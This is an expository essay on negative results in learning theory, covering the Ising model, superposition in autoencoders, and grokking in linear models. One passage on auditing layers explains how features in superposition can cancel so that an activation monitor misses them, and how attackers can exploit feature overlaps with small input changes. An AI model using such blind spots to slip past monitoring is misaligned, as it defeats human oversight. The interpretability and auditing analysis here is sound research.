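At any temperature above zero, adding a domain wall lowers the free energy once N exceeds e^(2J/kT). A long chain therefore breaks into stretches pointing in opposite directions, and its overall magnetization disappears. At kT = J/2, 55 spins are enough to make a wall favourable. At kT = J/10, it takes about 485 million spins, so a short, cold chain can look perfectly ordered even though an infinitely long one never is.

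Ising reached the same conclusion by counting arrangements exactly. In de Oliveira's notation, the average magnetization per spin is

m = sinh h / √(sinh² h + e^(−4J/kT)),

where h is proportional to the external field divided by the temperature. When the field goes to zero, so does sinh h, while the denominator stays above zero at any positive temperature. The magnetization therefore vanishes with the field.

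### Ising's step to three dimensions

Real magnets are three-dimensional. Ising (1925), in *Contribution to the Theory of Ferromagnetism*, claimed that "one does not arrive at a different result using a three-dimensional model". To show this, he imagined n₁ parallel chains, coupled so strongly that spins lying side by side always point the same way. The spins can then flip only in whole layers, so the crystal behaves like a single chain of layers. Each layer is n₁ times as strong a magnet as one spin, and a wall between layers takes n₁ times as much energy to form. With these substitutions, the formula for the chain again gives no magnetization without a field. Ising expected this special case to be more favourable to magnetism than a general three-dimensional model.

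The calculation is right for any fixed number of chains, but a crystal gets thicker as it gets longer. In a cube with 100 spins along each edge, a wall across the cube adds 2J × 10,000 = 20,000J of energy. The wall has only about 100 possible positions, which lower its free energy by about 4.6kT. The imbalance is greater in larger cubes. Ising's special case is therefore ordered if the layers grow with the crystal.

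Ising's thesis was more cautious than his paper. *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (Ising, Folk and colleagues, 2017) quotes a passage from the thesis in which Ernst Ising wrote that a spatial model might conceivably have the stability that the chain lacked, but that the calculation did not seem feasible. He expected, but had not shown, that the negative result would hold there too.

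He had some grounds for expecting this. *The Survival of Ernst Ising and the Struggle to Solve His Model* (Folk, 2022) reports that Ising also tried a double chain, a chain in which spins interact with their next-nearest neighbours, and a chain whose magnets can point in more than two directions. None of them was ferromagnetic. But all three variants kept the crucial assumption that creating a wall takes a fixed amount of energy however long the chain is, so they were not good evidence that the result is robust.

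Since iron is magnetic, at least one of Ising's assumptions had to be false for iron, and physicists disagreed about which. Lenz saw no way to change the assumptions about atoms, and wondered whether ferromagnetism was a state of thermal equilibrium. In 1932 John van Vleck blamed Ising's use of a product of two numbers, instead of two vectors, to represent the coupling between magnets. Wolfgang Pauli had suggested in 1930 that Ising's model would very likely be ferromagnetic on a three-dimensional lattice, and he was right.

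Ising's negative result also depends on the restriction to neighbouring elements, which his paper calls the model's essential characteristic. Ising and colleagues note that even a chain can be ordered at low temperature if the interaction between spins falls off more slowly than the inverse square of distance. A wall then disturbs so many distant pairs that its energy grows without limit as the chain gets longer. Either more dimensions or a longer-range interaction can therefore make order possible.

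### Peierls's argument

In 1936 Rudolf Peierls argued that the Ising model is ferromagnetic in two dimensions. De Oliveira recounts that Peierls had been irritated by a lecture in which a mathematician claimed that the model was not ferromagnetic in two or three dimensions, and that he set out to prove the opposite rather than look for the flaw.

On a square lattice, draw a line of unit length between every two neighbours that disagree. The lines join up into walls between regions of opposite spin, and a wall of length L costs energy 2JL. Someone tracing a wall can go straight on, left or right at each step, so the number of possible shapes grows at most about as 3^L. The free energy of a wall that passes through a given point is therefore at least about

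2JL − kT ln(3^L) = L(2J − kT ln 3).

This is positive if kT is below about 1.8J, and it increases with the length of the wall. In the chain, the number of places for a wall grew with the chain's length while the wall's energy stayed the same. Here the energy and the logarithm of the number of shapes both grow in proportion to L, so the temperature determines whether the energy outweighs the entropy.

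Small islands of reversed spins still appear. A single reversed spin has a wall of length 4 around it, which adds 8J of energy, and a large enough lattice will always contain some. In the chain, one wall with an energy of 2J was enough to reverse half the spins, but in the lattice, reversing a large region takes a long wall. At kT = J/2, each extra unit of length multiplies the probability of a wall by at most about 3e^(−4), or 0.055. The islands therefore stay small and scattered, and most spins agree.

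De Oliveira notes that Peierls's proof had a defect, which Robert Griffiths repaired in 1964, and that the argument extends easily to three dimensions. In 1941 Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier found the exact critical temperature of the square lattice, kT ≈ 2.27J. Peierls's argument gives a lower figure, 1.8J, partly because its estimate of 3^L wall shapes includes many impossible ones, such as walls that cross themselves.

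### Where each proof stops working

One can find the limit of either theorem by trying to repeat its proof for the richer system. The XOR proof needs a single layer, because a hidden unit can make the effect of one input depend on the other. The domain-wall argument works in one dimension but fails in two, where reversing a large region requires a long wall.

Showing that a proof fails does not show that its conclusion is false. It still took a specific network to show that two layers can compute XOR, and Peierls's argument to show that a two-dimensional magnet can be ordered.

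## Superposition: when linear models gain nothing from storing extra features

Whether an autoencoder gains from storing extra features depends on its activation function, its loss, and the statistics of its data. Adding a ReLU to the output of a linear autoencoder is enough to make superposition worthwhile on sparse data, just as one hidden unit is enough to compute XOR and one more dimension is enough to keep an Ising magnet ordered. Changing the loss or the data statistics can also make it worthwhile to store extra features, even without an activation function.

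### Twenty features in five dimensions

Elhage and colleagues compared two models that differ only in their last step. Both compress a list x of n feature values into a shorter list h = Wx of m numbers. The linear model then reconstructs the input as

x′ = WᵀWx + b,

while the other model computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the model stores feature i. The model reads the feature back by multiplying h by the same column, so the output for feature i also includes a contribution from any other active feature whose direction overlaps with Wᵢ. Both models compress the features linearly, so the ReLU changes only the readout.

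The data were artificial because nobody knows the true features of a real network. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The loss was the weighted squared error Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where a larger importance Iᵢ makes errors on feature i count more.

One set of runs used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear model kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the data were. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, at first by giving pairs of the less important features exactly opposite directions. On even sparser data, it used other arrangements that eventually included the most important features too. Runs with 80 features and 20 dimensions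 gave similar results.

The effect also occurs in larger models. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the ReLU model on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. At every width they report, the model stored more features than it had dimensions. Narrow models still dropped some features entirely, even though all the features were alike. Above a critical width, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features, the models stored all 10,000.

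### Why the linear model stops at m

Suppose that the features are independent and have the same variance v, and that the biases take their best values. The expected loss of the linear model is then

v · [ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iᵢ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² ].

Elhage and colleagues call the two parts feature benefit and interference. The first sum shrinks as the model stores more features at full length (‖Wᵢ‖ = 1). The second is zero only if all the directions are at right angles to each other. Since m dimensions can hold only m such directions, any further feature must overlap with another.

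The linear model never gains from this trade-off, and the case where all features are equally important shows why. In that case, the expression in brackets is the sum of the squared entries of 1 − WᵀW, where 1 is the identity matrix. WᵀW has n rows and columns, but everything passes through m numbers, so it sends at least n − m independent directions to zero. Each of those directions adds at least 1 to the sum, so the loss is at least v(n − m). Storing m features perfectly and replacing the others by their averages gives exactly this loss, so no arrangement of overlapping directions can do better.

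If the features differ in importance, the model drops the least important ones. For independent features, this amounts to keeping the top m principal components after weighting the features by importance.

Sparsity enters this argument only through v, which multiplies the loss of every arrangement by the same factor. Making the features rarer lowers all the losses without changing which arrangement is best, so sparsity did not affect which arrangement the linear model learned in the experiment.

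Shi and colleagues show that the loss is still at least v(n − m) when the decoder has its own matrix, so the result does not depend on using the same matrix for storing and reading. With a shared matrix, storing all n features at full length raises the minimum loss to vn(n − m)/m. For five features in two dimensions, arranging the directions as a regular pentagon gives a loss of 7.5v, compared with 3v for storing two features and dropping three. Yet the ReLU model learns a pentagon when five equally important features are rare enough.

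### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two equally important features and only one number in which to store them, shows what the ReLU contributes. Each feature is active with probability p, and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when active and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p/2 and its mean square is p/3, so its variance is p/3 − p²/4.

The model can store one feature and always output the average for the other, which gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. It can also store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1], so that h = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is zero, the linear readouts before adding biases are 0.8 and −0.8. The first is right, but the second should be zero. Each output is wrong by the value of the other feature. The best biases correct only the average error, leaving a variance of p/3 − p²/4 on each output, so the total loss is twice that of dropping a feature.

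A ReLU turns the −0.8 into zero, so the model makes no error when only one feature is active. When both are active, say at 0.8 and 0.3, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Both are wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6, so the squared errors of the two outputs add up to 1/3 on average when both features are active. This happens with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

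| Scheme | Expected loss | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one feature | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.031 | 0.098 |
| Store both in opposite directions, linear readout | 2(p/3 − p²/4) | 0.062 | 0.195 |
| Store both in opposite directions, ReLU readout | p²/3 | 0.003 | 0.270 |

The ReLU scheme has a lower loss than dropping a feature whenever p is below 4/7. The gap is very large for rare features, because the loss from dropping one is proportional to p, while the ReLU scheme makes errors only when two rare features are active at once.

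The linear model's failure here is milder than the factor of two suggests. If the entries of W shrink from 1 and −1 to 1/√2 and −1/√2, the cost falls to p/3 − p²/4, the same as for dropping a feature. Every W whose two squared entries add up to 1 has this cost. When features are equally important, overlapping directions are therefore among the linear model's best solutions, but no better than dropping a feature. Ordinary weight decay does not break the tie, since all these solutions have the same total squared weight, but a small difference in importance does. A researcher who looked only for overlapping directions could find them in a linear model and report superposition, even though the model explains only half the variance of each feature.

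### Changing the loss

The lower bound sums squared errors over all n outputs, most of which should be zero on any given input. Suppose instead that the loss counts only the error on one target feature per example, and that a model with no ReLU has to store 100 features in two dimensions. If the target is the only active feature, its output is ‖Wᵢ‖² times its value, so any vector Wᵢ of length 1 reconstructs it perfectly. The model can then store any number of features with zero loss.

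The same effect can occur when many features are active at once. Suppose the target is uniform between 0 and 1, and each of the other 99 features has a 95% chance of being active at a random value between 0 and 0.1. Nearly every example then contains dozens of interfering features. If the 100 directions are spaced evenly around a circle and share the common length that minimizes the loss, the expected loss is about 0.029. Storing two features perfectly and dropping the other 98 gives an expected loss of about 0.082.

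There are two good objections to treating this as superposition in a linear model. First, the loss does not account for the interference between features that makes superposition hard. Neighbouring directions on the circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so when one feature is active, its neighbours' outputs are almost as large. A later layer that read all the outputs would register dozens of inactive features as active. Second, the loss includes a step that picks out the target's output from the hundred, and selecting the largest of several numbers is not a linear operation.

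Both objections are correct, but they concern what the loss requires, and the network itself is still linear. Whether a network needs an activation function to benefit from overlapping directions depends on what its outputs are for. In a language model, for example, the last layer gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, and the cross-entropy loss used in training falls as the correct token's score rises relative to the others. Unlike the loss that scores only a target, cross-entropy depends on the wrong tokens' scores too, but it does not require them to be zero. With directions of equal length, each token gets the highest score when h points along its own direction, however many tokens there are. Making the directions longer widens the gaps between scores.

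Even a loss that scores every output can favour overlap in the linear model. With two features, dropping one and sharing the dimension between both give the same loss when errors are squared. Dropping a feature puts all the error on one output, whereas sharing spreads it over both. Raising errors to the fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily, so sharing gives a lower loss. At p = 0.1, with no activation function in either case, the loss is about 0.0079 for dropping a feature and at most 0.0046 for sharing, although the shared outputs are still poor reconstructions of the individual features.

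A similar effect appears in networks with ReLUs. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which 50 hidden neurons had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. This is harder than storage because the network has to calculate something new for every feature. In an early version, the network had a lower loss than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which seemed to show that neurons were serving several features at once. A later study traced this advantage to a connection that bypassed the neurons and mixed the inputs into the targets. The advantage disappeared when researchers removed the mixing.

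They then kept the clean task and changed the exponent in the loss. With squared error, the network again handled half the features and ignored the others. With every exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8, it spread the error almost evenly over all 100 features. In the network trained with an exponent of 4, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features. All of these networks had a ReLU, so having one was not sufficient for superposition on this task.

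### Correlated features

The lower bound also assumes that the features are uncorrelated. If x₁ and x₂ always have the same value, a linear model with W = [1/√2, 1/√2] outputs (x₁ + x₂)/2 for each, so a linear readout recovers both features exactly from one dimension, even though their directions overlap. If the features have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the same model explains a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance of each, which is 95% at ρ = 0.9 and 50% when they are uncorrelated.

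Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call this constructive interference. The signal that leaks into a feature's output from correlated features is, on average, evidence about that feature. Under their definition, which Shi and colleagues adopted, a set of features is in superposition if each one's direction overlaps with at least one other's and a single decoder recovers them all with an R² (fraction of variance explained) of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

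A feature in such a set is in linear superposition if some linear decoder reaches that accuracy, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder does. By this definition, principal component analysis can be a form of superposition. If the data vary in only m independent directions, a linear autoencoder with m dimensions reconstructs all n features perfectly, even when n is much larger than m.

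One can reply that two features with identical values are one feature with two names. On this view, the linear model stores m independent directions of variation, which is no more than its dimensions allow. Elhage and colleagues had already trained models on correlated pairs and described principal components and superposition as strategies that trade off against each other. They and Prieto and colleagues agree about what such models do and differ mainly over what to call it. The choice of term matters to an auditor, who may need to distinguish two properties that usually occur together, such as a request for medical advice and a mention of illness. A linear model that stores only their sum treats them as the same in the rare cases where only one is present.

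To study realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on Wikipedia text. They divided it into about 1.8 million passages and recorded which of 10,000 common words each passage contained. The words were the features, so the true features were known, and their correlations came from real text. For example, "January" appears more often with "February" and "December" than with "August".

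The decoder had a ReLU, but the model also used these correlations. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, as researchers have found in language models. No two were at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. "December" also helped reconstruct "Christmas" in passages that contained both.

The word "Beatles" shows the two mechanisms working together. The model reconstructed the word very badly when it was the only one in the input, but much better in real passages, with an R² above 0.5. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. When related words appeared without it, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal.

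At an R² threshold of 0.5, in a model with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, so the linear decoder recovered fewer words than the model had dimensions. Another 4,073 words, about five times the number of dimensions, were in non-linear superposition, and only a non-linear decoder could recover them. On this text, correlation substantially changed how the features were arranged, but most of the extra capacity still came from the ReLU.

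Weight decay favors projecting onto principal components over storing features at full length and filtering the interference. Projecting onto m components requires a total squared weight of only m, whereas storing features at full length requires roughly as much as the number of features stored. Consistent with this, Prieto and colleagues found that weight decay brought back clusters of related words that had faded in wider models. A toy model with independent features has no correlations to exploit. In such a model, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that increasing weight decay made the model drop features until it stored only about as many as it had dimensions.

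### The result that survives

A narrow negative result still holds. If features are uncorrelated, the decoder is linear, and the loss is the squared error summed over all features, then a model with m dimensions can't reconstruct n features better than it would by keeping m of them and dropping the rest. This is true however sparse the features are, and whether or not the encoder and decoder share a matrix.

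Relaxing any one of the three conditions allows a counterexample. A ReLU readout allows the scheme whose loss is p²/3, a loss that scores one target allows 100 features in two dimensions, and a strong correlation allows one number to carry two features. "Superposition needs nonlinearity" is therefore a fair summary of the original experiment, but it does not hold in general.

Real language models violate all three conditions. They contain activation functions and are trained with cross-entropy on text whose properties are correlated. Finding superposition in them would not by itself show which of these differences is responsible. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that cross-entropy may be part of the reason, since language models seem to superpose tokens strongly without the special training their toy model needed.

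### Superposition in language models

The clearest evidence comes from the last layer, where the features are known. A language model may have over 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions to represent them, so the tokens' vectors must overlap unless most of them have almost zero length. Liu and colleagues examined this layer in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) and concluded from the vectors' lengths and overlaps that the models represent tokens in strong superposition. The average squared overlap fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, as expected when vectors point in well-spread directions.

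Their toy model also predicts that the loss due to limited width should fall as 1/m. Across the four families, they fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. This fit is weaker evidence than the overlaps because other things change along with a model's width. Shi and colleagues also point out that the analysis did not measure the intermediate layers, where a model would represent more abstract properties.

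For those layers, researchers have to estimate the features, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few directions from a very large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million directions on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Fewer than 300 directions were active on a typical token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some directions responded to deception, power-seeking or security flaws in code, and changing their activity changed the model's output in corresponding ways.

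*Representational Capacity* (2026) treats such results as direct evidence of superposition, because the recovered features greatly outnumber the dimensions of the layer. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The researchers chose the size of the dictionary, and a large dictionary can split one feature of the model into several. About 65% of the directions in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which still leaves some 12 million. Shi and colleagues also report that dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting points did nearly as well on several standard tests. The number of dictionary entries is therefore not the number of features the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still calls superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established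 fact".

That is too cautious about the output layer, where the number of tokens is known. It is fair about the middle layers, where features very likely overlap but nobody can yet say how many a layer holds.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the number of effective features from how evenly activity is spread over a dictionary's entries. Their estimate agreed well with the true number in toy models, where the features are known. Compressed networks trained on algorithmic tasks appeared to have at most as many effective features as neurons, which the researchers attribute to inputs that were not sparse. This fits the toy model, in which a ReLU brings no benefit on dense data. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the estimate peaked in the early layers, but there it depends on the dictionary and so has the same problems.

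Real features also appear to be arranged differently than the model with independent features predicts. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a fairly small set of semantic features with human ratings and found that related features have aligned directions in language models, rather than nearly perpendicular ones. This resembles the clusters in the Wikipedia experiment. Overlap between two directions may therefore reflect a real relationship between the features, so an auditor should not assume it is merely noise.

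### Inspecting a layer in superposition

The surviving theorem limits what an auditor can do with a linear probe, a linear readout fitted to human-labelled examples. If a layer stores n uncorrelated features in m dimensions, the best linear readouts explain on average at most m/n of the features' variance. With ten times as many features as dimensions, the limit is one tenth. A low probe score is therefore poor evidence that a feature is absent.

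The limit is less discouraging if the auditor only needs to know whether a feature is present. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that linear readouts can access a number of features that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as long as few are active at once. The two results are consistent because they measure success differently. Suppose that a feature is 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 otherwise, and that a readout is always off by 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases perfectly. But the readout's squared error is 0.01, about ten times the error from always guessing the feature's average (0.001), so it scores badly on variance explained. Auditors who want to detect a rare property should score a probe on how well it detects that property.

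A probe is usually a better tool than a sparse autoencoder for detecting a property that researchers can name in advance. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison on 500 concepts in two of Google's open Gemma models, in which several methods trained on labelled examples detected the concepts better than sparse autoencoders did. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding properties that nobody thought to label.

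Such a dictionary can also help people correct a model. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues review, researchers trained a classifier to predict people's professions from text, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then read the 67 dictionary entries that most affected the classifier on Pythia-70M and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off the same number of random entries changed nothing. This worked even though the dictionary did not have to be a complete or unique account of the model's features.

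Superposition works well only on combinations of features that are common in training. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in two dimensions, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. With a ReLU, the model recovers any one of them perfectly when it is active alone. If all three are active at the same strength, their directions cancel and the hidden vector h is zero, just as it is when none are active. No decoder can distinguish these two cases, so a monitor that reads h would miss all three features, even if it had performed perfectly on inputs with one active feature.

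An attacker may also exploit the overlaps by making many small changes to the input that add up in one feature's output. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks. Making a network robust will not necessarily make it easier to inspect by removing superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that training image classifiers to resist attacks reduced the estimated number of features when the task was hard for the network's size, but sometimes increased it when the network had capacity to spare.

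## Grokking: delayed generalization with and without nonlinearity

Researchers have found grokking, or delayed generalization, in ordinary linear regression, and in 2026 three of them proved that it occurs there. The belief that linear models cannot grok comes from a popular explanation that a network groks when it stops behaving like a linear model and begins to learn features. A model that always stays linear could not make that switch. Nobody had proved this belief, and the negative result about superposition doesn't support it, because that result concerns what a linear model stores at its optimum, not when the model generalizes during training.

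### Memorizing a table, then finding the rule

In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock, so 96 + 3 = 2. Power and colleagues gave their transformer each number as a separate symbol, with no information about numerical order.

The network took much longer to generalize when it had less training data. When it trained on 25–30% of the entries in a table for combining permutations, removing one percentage point of the entries raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

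Some networks that learned addition modulo 97 arranged the numbers in a circle. If each number a is placed at an angle of a/97 of a full turn, adding the angles gives the right answer because sums past a full turn wrap around. Nothing in the input suggested a circle, so the networks must have built it during training.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a network groks when it starts in the lazy (kernel) regime, fits the training data with its initial features, and learns better features only later. The main example is a two-layer network learning a quadratic function of D inputs. To generalize, the network needs on the order of D² examples if it keeps its initial features, but only on the order of D if it learns better ones. When the number of examples is between the two, the network can fit the training data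 early and generalize late. Multiplying the output by a larger constant, which makes training lazier, lengthened the delay, and a small enough constant removed it.

This network had no weight decay and its weights grew during training, which is evidence against earlier theories that attributed grokking to shrinking weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that grokking is often correlated with weight size, but that the causal relationship is still unclear.

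Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, studied training with a small weight decay λ and initial weights multiplied by a large factor α. They proved that a broad class of networks behaves like a kernel model until a time of about (ln α)/λ, and soon afterwards approaches a different solution that favours small weights. The change happens around then because weight decay shrinks the initial weights in proportion to e^(−λt), which by that time has cancelled the factor α and left the weights too small to keep the network behaving like a kernel model.

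On this account, developers can avoid grokking. *Position* (2025) treats it as a case of poor initialization, which smaller initial weights or a smaller output scale will correct. Liu and colleagues induced grokking on images and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

An example from Lyu and colleagues shows that grokking does not require nonlinearity in the inputs. The network's output is Σₖ(uₖ² − vₖ²)xₖ, which is linear in the input x but not in the weights u and v. They trained it on 256 examples with 100,000 features each, only three of which determined the label. The network fitted the training data quickly but reached 100% test accuracy much later. This leaves open whether a model that is linear in its weights can grok. If grokking happens when a network leaves the kernel regime, such a model should never grok, because it always stays in that regime.

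### Ridge regression

Ridge regression is linear regression with weight decay. The model's output is θ·φ(x), where θ is a list of m weights and φ(x) is a list of m features that stay fixed during training. A linearized network has the same form, apart from a term that does not change. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that ridge regression can go through all three stages of grokking. The model fits the training data early, its test error stays high long afterwards, and that error eventually becomes small.

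The delay occurs because n examples constrain at most n directions in the space of weights. With 100 examples and 1,000 weights, at least 900 directions are unseen, meaning moving the weights along them changes no prediction on the training data. The random initial weights also have components along these directions, and those components make predictions on new inputs less accurate.

In the simplest case, the correct weights are all zero. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ multiplies the weight along a seen direction by 1 − ηs − ηλ, where the eigenvalue s measures how strongly the training inputs extend in that direction. Along an unseen direction, s is zero, so the factor is 1 − ηλ and only weight decay shrinks the weight. With η = 0.1, s = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the factors are 0.89999 and 0.99999.

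| Steps | Weight left along the seen direction | Weight left along an unseen direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 99.99% |
| 44 | 1% | 99.96% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 90% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 37% |
| 460,000 | practically 0 | 1% |

A hundredfold reduction takes 44 steps along the seen direction (46 in the continuous-time approximation) and about 460,000 along an unseen one. Between steps 50 and 1,000, the squared error from unseen directions falls by only about 2%, so anyone watching the test error would probably conclude that training had finished.

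The delay is proportional to 1/λ, so ten times as much weight decay cuts it to about 46,000 steps, and without any the model never generalizes. Xu and colleagues confirmed this experimentally, and a two-layer ReLU network responded similarly to the same settings. When the correct weights are not zero, strong weight decay makes the fit less accurate, because the final weight along a seen direction is only s/(s + λ) of its correct value. That is 99.99% in this example, but it would be 50% with λ = 1.

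Weight decay pulls the weights along unseen directions towards zero, whether or not zero is correct. Ridge regression therefore generalizes only if the correct predictions depend little on those directions, which Xu and colleagues ensure by assuming enough training examples relative to the size of the correct weights. During the long delay before generalization, training only shrinks the random initial weights along those directions, so there is no delay if training starts from θ = 0.

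Lyu and colleagues' formula, (ln α)/λ, gives the same delay. With α = 100 and λ = 0.0001, it comes to about 46,000 units of training time, or 460,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. In both cases, the delay is the time weight decay takes to shrink the initial weights a hundredfold. Lyu and colleagues' network can then learn features, whereas ridge regression has none to learn, so the length of a delay is poor evidence about whether features have changed.

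*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the pattern more generally as fast convergence to the kernel solution, followed by a slow drift towards a solution with smaller weights. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody has yet proved all three stages for a network that moves from the kernel regime to feature learning. Lyu and colleagues proved that the change of solution is sharp, but not that the network reaches the best of the small-weight solutions.

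### How a threshold can produce a jump

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found that the sudden rise in test accuracy in grokking can come from how researchers define accuracy. They trained one linear model to imitate another on random inputs, mostly without weight decay, and solved the equations for the whole course of training.

In their setup, the training loss and the test loss both measure the gap between the two models' weights. The test loss counts the gap equally in every direction, but the training loss counts it more in directions where the training inputs vary more. Gradient descent also closes the gap fastest in those directions. Late in training, the remaining gap lies mainly in directions that hardly affect the training loss, so the test loss takes longer to become small.

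The delay is longest when the number of inputs d is close to the number of examples N. At a learning rate of 0.01, the paper's approximate formula gives a delay of about 40 steps for d/N = 0.1 and about 56,000 steps for d/N = 0.9. If d is greater than N, the training examples don't cover every input direction, and without weight decay the test loss never reaches zero.

To turn this into a classification task, Levi and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, accuracy depends on the loss as follows.

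| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 25% |
| 0.001 | 68% |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% |

Late in training the loss falls roughly exponentially, so each tenfold drop takes about as long as the one before. The accuracy curve looks flat and then rises sharply, although nothing unusual happens to the model when its loss passes the threshold used to define accuracy. Kumar and colleagues also warn that accuracy curves for regression tasks depend on the chosen metric, and they analyse the loss instead.

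The threshold explains why the rise is sudden, but the delay is real, since it also appears in the loss. This account also doesn't fit the original experiment well. A transformer's answer to a sum is either right or wrong, with no adjustable tolerance. In Power and colleagues' run on division, the test loss also rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell, whereas in the linear model it falls throughout.

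### Classes that are almost separable

Test loss can also rise and then fall without feature learning. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025) found this in logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. Their two classes differ along one input, and the other d inputs are pure noise.

The classifier can always lower its training loss by increasing the weight on the useful input, and sometimes by increasing the weights on the noise inputs. If there is only one noise input and it happens to be positive for every training example of one class and negative for every example of the other, increasing its weight lowers the training loss but doesn't help on new data. This is unlikely with one noise input and many examples, but with many noise inputs it is easy to find a weighted combination that separates the classes in the same way.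 In large datasets, the boundary between these two cases is at d = N/2, where d is the number of noise inputs and N is the number of training examples.

If d is above N/2, the weights on the noise keep growing along with the useful weight, and the classifier never generalizes perfectly. If d is below N/2, the noise weights level off while the useful weight continues to grow, so test accuracy approaches 100%. Just below the boundary, the noise weights level off only after becoming very large, so the classifier resembles an overfitted one for a long time before generalizing. This delay grows without limit as d/N approaches one half. In runs with 40,000 examples, Beck and colleagues saw a substantial delay only close to this point. They compare the delay to the way physical systems slow down near a critical point, and conjecture that other cases of grokking also occur near critical points.

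Delayed generalization can also occur without being near such a boundary. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) found a delay in a linear classifier whose classes have a fixed gap between them. The classifier's intercept at first depends on all the training examples, but later depends mostly on those closest to the boundary between the classes. If most of these belong to one class, the intercept drifts away from its best value. The resulting error fades only as the other weights grow, and they grow roughly with the logarithm of training time. The delay appears in ordinary accuracy, measured without a tolerance, and requires neither weight decay nor large initial weights.

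Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also report grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models. They induced it on arithmetic data by adding irrelevant inputs, which fits the role of noise in Beck and colleagues' model.

### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

None of these linear models has to build anything like the circle of numbers. There is good reason to think a model with fixed features could not learn modular addition that way, no matter how long it trained.

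Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, proved a negative result for kernel methods. They define a kernel method as one that uses a kernel K fixed before training and outputs a weighted sum of the functions K(·, xᵢ), one for each training example xᵢ. They also assume that the method treats all symbols alike, so renaming the numbers in the data renames its predictions in the same way and changes nothing else. Gradient descent from ordinary random weights has this property if each number is represented as a separate symbol.

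The addition table modulo p has p² entries. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that there is a constant C such that, with fewer than Cp² training entries, the method's expected squared error over the whole table is at least half that of always outputting zero. To get below that error, the method needs at least a constant fraction of the table, however large p is.

The argument depends on scrambled versions of the addition table, made by shuffling the names of the rows, the columns and the answers separately. A method that treats all symbols alike has the same expected error on each scrambled table as on the original, so its expected error on addition equals its average error over all scrambled tables.

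The kernel and the training inputs determine which functions the method can combine, and the answers determine only their weights. The method must therefore use the same set of functions for every scrambled table. A table can be written as a list of p³ numbers that record whether each possible equation a + b = c is true. Once the average is subtracted, the scrambled tables vary equally in every direction of a (p − 1)³-dimensional space. Each training entry determines whether p of these equations are true, so n entries give the method at most np functions. On average, these functions can account for at most a fraction np/(p − 1)³ of the variation, which is close to n/p², the share of the table in the training set.

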